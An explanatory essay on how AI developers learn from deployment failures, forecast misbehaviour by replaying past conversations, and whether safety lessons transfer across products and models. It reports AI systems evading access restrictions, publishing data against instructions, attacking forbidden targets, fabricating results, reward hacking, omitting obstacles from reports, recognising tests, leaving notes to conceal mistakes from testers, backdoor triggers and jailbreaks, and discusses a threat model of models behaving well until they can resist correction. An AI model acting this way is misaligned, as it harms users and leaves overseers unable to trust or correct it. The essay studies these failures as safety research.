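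The aviation programme is only a partial precedent for secrecy because it publishes what went wrong without naming who did it. California plans to do something similar with anonymised summaries. New York exempts the incident reports themselves from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so a rival developer with the same flaw could not use that law to learn of it. So few developers are large enough to have such incidents that even a summary without names may be easy to trace to its source, and officials may respond by making it too vague to be useful.

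Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information than privacy or security. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a lab regards as vital intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A company that withholds this information asks the public to take its word about the danger. A third party bound to secrecy, such as a regulator's technical staff, could read the disputed passage and decide whether it must stay secret.

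Carmakers have operated with more openness for years. NHTSA tells them that it will not keep most crash details confidential, and it still receives thousands of reports. But NHTSA can compel those reports, and publication might still discourage voluntary ones. That is a good reason to protect researchers and employees who volunteer warnings. Serious failures that a company must already report by law should still be made public once a repair is in place or a fixed period, such as 90 days, has passed.

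## Turning failures into tests for the next model

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model can repeat a failure that engineers had fixed in the old one. If the daughter's letter about the talking doll reaches the company that developed the doll's model, its engineers can turn the conversation into a test and run it on every later model before release. They would need many versions of the test, with other medicines, other reasons for stopping and longer chats beforehand, because a model could learn to handle only the original conversation.

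A test built from a past failure covers a danger that is already known. It cannot show how often that danger will come up in ordinary use, or whether the new model has a fault that no earlier model had. A developer can estimate how often failures will occur, and look for new ones, by taking a large random sample of past conversations, having the new model write the next reply in each, and counting what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*.

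### A long-running model in staff use

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The model could work by itself for very long periods, and OpenAI let some of its staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. It sometimes got around restrictions on what it could access. In one case it published results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour.

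Many safety controls check one action at a time. A model that works for days can take a series of actions that each look acceptable but together produce a result the user would have forbidden. A short test leaves little time for this to happen.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model further. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better, and the model then behaved as intended for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has checked what is happening. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access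 and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

OpenAI reports that when a model did better on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. This matters because a model can learn to pass a test without improving anywhere else. But OpenAI gave almost no numbers, leaving out how many failures it had seen, how many tests it wrote and how far the rate of misbehaviour fell. It also changed the training, the monitoring and the controls available to users at about the same time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change helped. The replay is only modest evidence, since a model may not misbehave every time it faces the same situation.

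The pause also came too late to stop the model's published results from spreading. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people had already used them in their own work. Nobody was hurt, because the results described a faster way to train a small language model, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to recall something more harmful, such as a leaked password.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* praises the company for the pause and its candour, but objects to how it responded. Mowshowitz argues that learning from use works if a developer finds the underlying problem, and that a developer who keeps patching individual symptoms is "sitting on a time bomb". He thinks the underlying problem here is that the model will break restrictions to finish a task. The monitor limits the damage but does not change that tendency. Training the model to remember instructions does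 more, because forgetting can cause many different failures, but it would not help if the model remembers an instruction and disregards it.

### Testing for the fault behind the failure

OpenAI also built a test from its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model an extremely hard cybersecurity problem and places an easier target nearby that the model has no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts when it ran at maximum effort without its usual safeguards.

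OpenAI says it did not create training exercises to match this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If that is true, Astra learned something broader than how to avoid repeating one incident. The test has also been useful for later models. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for its predecessor.

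Astra did worse on a similar test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute gave it simulated cybersecurity challenges in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (about one in eight) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Nothing real was at risk, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might have behaved better in a real one. Still, Astra had scored zero on OpenAI's test, where the temptation was only slightly different. This supports Mowshowitz's worry, and OpenAI itself warns that the zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

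Developers can check for narrow learning by keeping some test material out of training. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used for training.

Another check uses old conversations in which users flagged a false statement. OpenAI has the new model answer again and counts how often it repeats the flagged error and how often it makes any error. Astra improved on both measures. If repeats of flagged errors had fallen sharply while the overall error rate barely changed, the model would probably have learned particular corrections without becoming more accurate.

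Tests made from failures, like those OpenAI added after the flattery episode, are deliberately difficult, so their scores do not show how often a model will fail in everyday use.

### Forecasting from ordinary conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast those everyday rates for OpenAI's models. Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 and has recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2. The researchers pick users' messages at random and cut each conversation off just after the chosen message. For example, a chat about back pain might end where the user asks whether to double a dose. They then give GPT-5.4 the shortened conversation, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and have it write the next reply.

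An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Graders with fixed instructions label each reply for the kinds already on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur in real use. After the release, the same graders label replies from real use, and the researchers compare the two rates.

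In the paper's notation, *r*_c(*X*→*Y*) is the rate of misbehaviour *c* when model *X* continues conversations that people had with model *Y*. The rate when people actually use *X* is *r*_c(*X*), so the forecast is

*r*_c(*X*) ≈ *r*_c(*X*→*Y*)

If GPT-5.4 writes 100,000 replies to conversations from GPT-5.2 and the graders label 25 of those replies hateful, the forecast for hateful content is 25 per 100,000.

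Because the new model writes only one reply, nobody has to guess what the user would have said next, which is the usual difficulty with replaying long conversations. But the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the test can't show whether the new model would gradually make people dependent on it. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, chats with attached files and everything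 sent through the API, so the forecast would not include conversations with a doll that reaches its model through the API.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
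| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row. Misreporting of tool results tripled from one model to the next, and OpenAI could have known this before release. The method did much worse on emotional reliance, which was forecast to fall slightly but rose about two and a half times. Part of that error may come from generating only one new reply per conversation, which left out earlier replies by GPT-5.4 that might have encouraged the attachment.

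A developer deciding whether to release a model will first want to know which problems are likely to get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the true rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven, a much smaller lead.

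The predicted rates were also fairly close to the observed ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 5 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200.

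That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction would have given a correlation of about 0.87, compared with about 0.88 for the simulation.

Williams and colleagues found the same thing with a stricter test. The simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the nine that changed less.

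The split makes the simulation look better than it would to a developer before release, who doesn't know which rates will change, only which ones the simulation forecasts will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight rates then moved in the forecast direction. The 92% figure comes from comparing simulated rates for both models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Developers should probably compare simulated rates too.

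The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at what had happened in use. The simulation's advantage over difficult prompts could easily have been luck with the March forecasts (*p* = 0.13). It looked solid with the April forecasts (*p* = 0.006), but the team then found a mistake that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage, and correcting it weakened the result to *p* = 0.047. The paper reports all three figures and says the last should not count as confirmation, so the evidence that simulation beats difficult prompts is promising but not yet firm.

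### The calculator error

*Calculator hacking* means a model uses its web browser to do a sum and then acts as though it had searched for the answer. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developer wanted. The user may get the right number but will think it came from a source.

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their audit detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have found it beforehand. Unlike a test built from an incident, the audit didn't require anyone to think of calculator hacking first. But this is the only new form of misalignment the researchers know of in those conversations, and it was relatively common, so the audit has not yet been shown to catch anything subtle.

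Forecasting its rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. In 700,000 replies, those rates give about 12 and 246 cases, so chance cannot explain the gap. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the simulation also predicted a fall when the rate actually rose. If OpenAI had made a limit of 10 per 100,000 a condition of release, GPT-5.4 would have passed in simulation and then exceeded the limit more than threefold in real use.

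A forecast can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers took conversations from GPT-5.4's real use, cut them in the same way and had GPT-5.4 write the last reply again. This gives *r*_c(5.4→5.4), and the whole error splits into two factors:

*r*_c(5.4) / *r*_c(5.4→5.2) = [*r*_c(5.4) / *r*_c(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*_c(5.4→5.4) / *r*_c(5.4→5.2)]

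Only the setting differs in the first bracket, and only the conversations differ in the second. The model is the same in both. The left side is about 21 for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic setting, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5, so the second bracket can be no larger than that. The setting must then account for a factor of at least eight.

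The researchers suspect that the simulation ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since addressed the difference. That is encouraging for later forecasts, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will talk about.

A developer can calculate the two brackets only after release, when the new model has its own conversations. But the developer can check the setting earlier by running the *current* model on its own past conversations. If the simulated rate of some misbehaviour is far from the real rate, the developer should distrust the forecast for that misbehaviour in the next model.

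### How often models recognise a test

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and 5.1% of simulated ones. For conventional tests of coding, mathematics and honesty, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

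Models can often recognize conventional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. On two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people might grade or monitor it in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use.

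Newer models mention being evaluated more often. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception over three days and found that it did so in about half of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. According to the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model showed still more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

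### Models that act on files and websites

Developers can safely test a chatbot's replies because they are only text. An AI agent might delete a file or send a message, so testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate those systems. When the agent asks to open a file or visit a page, the second model invents a plausible result. To make these results realistic, they gave it the record of what originally happened, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past requests and results, and read-only access to online services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model was then shown the real and simulated versions of each task and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated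 version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used the same approach before it released GPT-6 Astra. On 54,218 past staff tasks, an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour means actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and access keys more often than Sol.

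The simulation was also less convincing this time. The judging model mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI puts more weight on the 42.6% because several different models had produced the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it thought it was being evaluated, but it may sometimes have recognised the simulation without mentioning it in its reasoning.

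### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so nobody else can repeat these forecasts exactly. The researchers tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains anonymised chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside tester could use WildChat to spot a large difference between two companies' models, but would often be wrong about a small one.

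Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. For the kinds of misbehaviour that depend on it, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, because its users were talking to OpenAI's models. Other developers could test this by comparing WildChat forecasts with their own private records and publishing the result.

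### What past conversations leave out

A simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. By the detection formula used earlier for stage gates, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. With 900 million weekly users, a failure much rarer than that could still reach thousands of people a week.

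A developer can find somewhat rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations in which they are likely. If one conversation in 100 is about medicines, the developer could make such conversations half of the sample, then give each one less weight when calculating the overall failure rate. This works only if the developer already suspects where the danger lies. Otherwise, it still needs red teams and tests built from incidents.

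Replaying old conversations also cannot test a model's new abilities. People did not ask last month's chatbot to pay their bills because it couldn't, so replaying those conversations cannot show how a new model with access to a bank account will behave.

Users change even when the product stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions. This variation is a reason to use the most recent conversations available. The OpenAI safety card for GPT-5.5 also warns that its forecasts describe a particular moment.

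The forecasts also depend on automated graders, and the check after release uses the same ones. If a grader misses a subtle kind of flattery in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will appear accurate even though both rates are too low. OpenAI had checked its graders for earlier models, but some of them need to read the chain of thought. To label a statement a knowing falsehood, for instance, the grader looks for reasoning in which the model treats the statement as untrue.

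GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is a less reliable guide to its reasoning than its predecessors' were, because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning and better able to control what it wrote. A fall in the measured rate of dishonesty could therefore mean that a new model is more honest, or only that it leaves less evidence for the grader. People can check for false statements in a random sample of the replies that the graders passed, because they can verify a claim without knowing what the model was thinking.

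## Whether the lessons carry over to other applications and stronger models

Suppose the company that makes the talking doll learns that the doll's language model has spent a year in a popular chatbot and given very few dangerous replies. The company would like to use that record as evidence that the doll is safe. Similarly, a developer about to release a stronger model would like to use the previous model's record as evidence that the new one is safe. *Transfer* is the degree to which a lesson from one model or application makes another one safer.

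### A formula for transfer

The formula for Waymo's overall crash rate also gives a model's overall failure rate *R*, if *w*ᵢ is now the share of exchanges that belong to situation *i* and *r*ᵢ is the model's failure rate there:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Moving a model to a new product changes the share of each kind of situation, because different people use it for different things. A new model changes the failure rates. A new ability, such as moving a robot arm, adds kinds of situation to the sum.

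Take an invented model that fails once in 100,000 ordinary exchanges and once in 1,000 exchanges with someone in crisis. If 1% of a chatbot's exchanges involve a crisis, the number of failures per 100,000 exchanges is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 2

In a care device for recently bereaved people, 30% of exchanges might involve a crisis:

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 100 ≈ 31

The device fails about 15 times as often as the chatbot, although the model is the same.

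An update can even make one product safer and the other more dangerous. Suppose the next model fails once in 500,000 ordinary exchanges but 1.5 times in 1,000 crisis exchanges. The chatbot's failure rate falls from 2 to 1.7 per 100,000 exchanges, while the care device's rises from 31 to 45. A developer who looked only at the chatbot would see an improvement and miss the increase in the care device's failures.

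Pollsters use the same arithmetic when they have interviewed too few young people and give each young person's answer more weight. OpenAI made a related estimate in its safety card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Using people's conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, it estimated that about 47 in 100,000 of the new model's outputs would break its harassment policy (99.9534% would not). That estimate excludes OpenAI's other safeguards, so the rate of violations in ChatGPT should be lower. A doll that runs on the same model would have a different mix of conversations and perhaps none of those safeguards.

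Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty. A random sample of 100,000 chatbot exchanges would include about 1,000 crisis exchanges and, on average, one crisis failure. If the developer sees one failure in those 1,000, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 4.7 in 1,000. At that rate, the care device would fail about 143 times per 100,000 exchanges instead of 31. The developer needs more crisis exchanges to narrow this range, because even a million more homework questions would barely help.

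The calculation also assumes that the model handles a crisis equally well wherever it occurs. That is doubtful, because OpenAI found that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, and a widow may talk to her doll every night for a year. The developer can treat long and short crisis conversations as separate kinds, but it then has fewer examples of each.

### Situations nobody has observed

Now suppose the care device gets arms, and 2% of its exchanges end with it helping someone out of a chair. The chatbot never lifted anyone, so its record is compatible with any failure rate for lifting, from 0% to 100%. The device's overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about 30 to about 2,030 per 100,000. Reweighting the chatbot's conversations can't narrow that range, because none of them involved lifting.

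Testing lifting directly can narrow the range. By the rule of three, 3,000 supervised lifts without a failure would lower the upper end from 2,030 to about 32.

Dropping someone is also worse than giving a bad reply, and *R* counts the two equally. To allow for this, a developer can multiply each term by the average harm *h*ᵢ that such a failure causes:

Expected harm = *w*₁*r*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ*h*ₙ

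A new ability can raise *h* even if the model makes no more mistakes than before. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an AI agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent assumed this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A chatbot that misread the same instruction would only have written an unhelpful reply.

### From one model to the next

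OpenAI's 2026 models are a good test of whether lessons carry over to later models, because one company built them in quick succession and knew how the earlier ones had failed. Their behaviour did not improve steadily. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's staff, far more often than GPT-5.5. These actions included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI attributed them to Sol's eagerness to finish the task and its habit of assuming that it could do anything the user had not forbidden.

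GPT-6 Astra then did better than Sol. But Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, showed more deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. According to the safety card that Mowshowitz quotes, the two models had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI had to adjust which requests they refuse.

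Experience with one model therefore did not reliably make the next one behave better. But OpenAI detected these setbacks before public release and withheld one of the models. Knowledge of where to look for problems carried over most dependably.

OpenAI warns, though, that a test environment one generation of models takes for real may look obviously artificial to the next. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so takes an unchanged score as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That is possible, but it is hard to predict whether a test will overstate or understate a model's safety. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being tested, which it calls *metagaming*, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model trying to look good in tests would presumably do the opposite.

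In the same study, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in use. A test like this can help a developer choose between two models even when it gives the wrong failure rate for both. It would be a poor basis for a stage gate that sets a maximum failure rate, such as one in 10,000 tasks, unless the developer had recently checked its results against live use.

### From conversation to action

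Much of a chatbot's safety training consists of text requests and replies. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024), Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when they control a web browser. They wrote 100 harmful tasks, and models that refused such requests as chatbots often attempted them as browser agents. When people reworded the requests to get past refusals, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one built on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

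Those models are two years old, and developers have since trained models specifically to act as agents, so the gap may well be smaller now. But lessons can fail to carry over even between two tests of agents. GPT-6 Astra left a forbidden target alone in OpenAI's test, then attacked outside targets in one in eight runs of a similar British test.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed, gives a more general reason for caution. Research benchmarks miss much of the complexity of the real world, and simple choices in experimental design can greatly change the values a model appears to have. If rewording a question can change those apparent values, switching the model from answering questions to operating a computer can probably change them more.

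A lesson can fail to carry over in more ways when the model controls a robot. Hundt and colleagues had already found language models approving dangerous commands for robots, and a model that refuses all of them may still direct a robot badly. Sinha and colleagues distinguish faults in a robot's reasoning from faults in its actions and from mismatches between the two. A robot may plan sensibly to pick up a bag of crisps and then crush it, or describe a safe plan and do something else. Safety training in conversation addresses the robot's reasoning but doesn't change how it grips objects.

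Even a model that reasons well about a danger may fail to do so when the instruction doesn't mention it. If someone asks a chatbot whether to mix bleach with ammonia, the question points to the danger, but a robot told to "clean the kitchen" has to recognise the two bottles under the sink and recall that their contents are dangerous to mix. Its control software then has to act on the warning in time. Sinha and colleagues add that when one program plans and another controls the motors, a timing mismatch between them can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. Testing the planner and the controller separately would miss this problem.

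Their paper uses hypothetical cases and has no measurements, so it shows where transfer could fail but not how often it does. The most useful evidence would come from giving one model matched tasks as a chatbot, as a software agent and as the planner for a simulated robot, and comparing the three failure rates for each kind of danger. If the rates rose and fell together across many models, a developer could learn something about the robot from easy tests in conversation. Otherwise, a good record in conversation would be weak evidence that the robot is safe.

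Faults may carry over more easily than safety does. Sinha and colleagues describe how a robot's model could inherit a *backdoor* from the language model it was built on. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Someone who had tampered with the original training data could then switch off the robot's safety rules by including a phrase such as "for testing only" in an instruction. The robot's maker usually can't inspect the original training data.

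### Side effects of adapting a model

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model often trains the model further for that use, which is called *fine-tuning*. This can change other behaviour unintentionally. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, for example, models made more errors after other researchers trained them to sound warm.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When they then asked the model about other things, it behaved badly in ways unrelated to code in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions. For example, it gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

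The wider misbehaviour depended on why users wanted the code as well as on the code itself. It did not appear when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. In another version, they trained the model to write flawed code only when a trigger was present. The model then misbehaved on other subjects only when it saw the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have judged the model safe.

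A doll maker is unlikely to train its model on sabotaged code, but it might use thousands of conversations in which the doll agrees with its owner and begs not to be left alone. Nobody can predict what else the model will learn from them. In terms of the formula, fine-tuning can change every *r*, including the rates for situations that the new training didn't cover. The maker should therefore repeat the full range of safety tests after fine-tuning, because tests of the new job alone would have missed what Betley and colleagues found.

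Robot makers face the same problem with less experience. Much of a chatbot's safety comes from further training after it has learned from large amounts of text. Sinha and colleagues say that robotics has barely begun this later stage, and that nobody yet knows how much it can improve safety on particular tasks without reducing a model's general competence. A loss of general competence could itself cause accidents. For example, a robot trained to fold towels better might become worse at recognising a space heater and leave the towels on top of it.

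### A repair that stays in one product

The omissions in GPT-6.2 show how narrow a repair's effect can be. Suppose a user asks the model to reconcile a year of invoices, but the March file is missing, and the model reconciles the other eleven months and writes a summary that never mentions March. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) classifies this kind of failure as "blocker deception".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in the coding agent Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Those instructions are part of Codex and don't change the model, so a company that uses GPT-6.2 through the API to schedule carers' visits gets the same tendency to omit things but not the instructions that counteract it. An address missing from the carers' schedule could leave someone without a visit, which is more serious than a missing file in an accounts department.

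The benefit also depends on how much of the model's use happens in the repaired product. If Codex accounted for 40% of all use and the instructions prevented 80% of omissions there, total omissions would fall by 32%.

Other companies can add their own instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a guide with example prompts for developers to put into their apps. Developers can use one of these to instruct the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, and to stop and ask if something blocks its work. That would probably help with the missing file, but only in apps whose developers use the prompt.

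Instructions can also stay in place after the behaviour they were written to correct has changed. The guide advises developers who switch to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the new model is already briefer than earlier ones. An old instruction to keep reports short might make it leave out even more. The model's new brevity may also have contributed to the original omissions, although that is only a guess. OpenAI could test it by asking for reports of different lengths and counting how many of each length mention the obstacle.

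How far a repair travels depends largely on where the developer puts it.

| Where the repair is | Other products on the same model | The next model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in one product | Only if their makers copy them | Needs checking, because the same words may have a different effect |
| A monitor on the developer's own service | Covered if they use the service in a way the monitor checks | Continues if the developer keeps it, but may catch less |
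| Further training of the model | Covered once they switch to the new version | Later training may undo it |
| A limit on what one product can do | Not covered | Continues until someone lifts it |

Monitoring applied to more applications than the Codex instructions did. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it began monitoring customers' use with a system like the one it used on its own staff's work. It checked all use in which the model operated tools, which took significant computing power. That would cover a care app that edits a calendar but not a doll that only talks.

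Waymo has less of this problem because it controls both the driving software and the cars. It could therefore send a fix for how its cars behave around stopped school buses to the whole fleet in under two weeks, although violations continued. A model developer whose customers build the products can deliver a fix that quickly only by making it in the model or in the service those customers share.

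### Small steps and failures nobody can undo

Supporters of staged deployment, including OpenAI, argue that it can work even if some lessons carry over imperfectly. If each system differs only slightly from one that people already understand, they say, most of its failures will be familiar, and the new ones will be small enough to notice and repair. A developer who moves from 1% crisis conversations to 3% and then to 10% can correct the estimate at each step, and will know far more at 30% than if it had jumped there from 1%.

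Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, reject this reasoning for very capable AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can train a model until it behaves as they want, but cannot choose or inspect the goals that produce the behaviour. A model that has the wrong goals and understands its situation has a reason to behave well only until it is capable enough to stop people from retraining it or switching it off. Developers do all their learning before that point, and their methods have to work the first time a model passes it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach to repair after launch.

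The difficulty remains even if a model's abilities grow in small steps. At some step people lose the power to correct the model, and all the earlier steps took place while they still had that power.

The formula makes the objection more precise if we divide all situations into those in which people could still correct the system and those in which they could not. Every observation so far comes from the first kind, so the failure rate in the second is unknown, just as the rate for lifting was when the model had only chatted. But a developer can test lifting with a nurse standing by, while nobody can safely test a failure that people couldn't reverse. A model may also behave differently because it can tell which kind of situation it is in, whereas a person's weight doesn't depend on whether the robot is supervised.

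How much a clean record counts against this possibility depends on how well a model can hide. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is behaving well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. If such a model would certainly get through a year without revealing itself, a clean year leaves the chance at 10%, because a safe model would have produced the same record. If the deceptive model had a 50% chance of revealing itself during the year, a clean year would lower the figure to about 5%. If it had only a 5% chance, the figure would fall only to about 9.5%.

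Current models are imperfect at hiding their reasoning and mistakes. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cannot yet consistently disguise its reasoning on more complicated problems, although it is improving. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol many times left instructions during its training for later versions of itself on how to conceal mistakes or odd behaviour from testers. Other models exchanged methods of attack by posting messages in an internal software repository before they broke into Hugging Face.

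Supporters can fairly point out that OpenAI discovered the concealment while the models were still weak enough to stop, which is how small steps are supposed to work. Critics can reply that developers find only the concealment that fails. These cases don't settle the matter. A model may hide its mistakes because training rewarded it for appearing to succeed, and none of the incidents involved a model known to be waiting for a chance to escape control. But the incidents do show that concealment can arise without anyone intending it, so critics now have evidence for that part of their argument.

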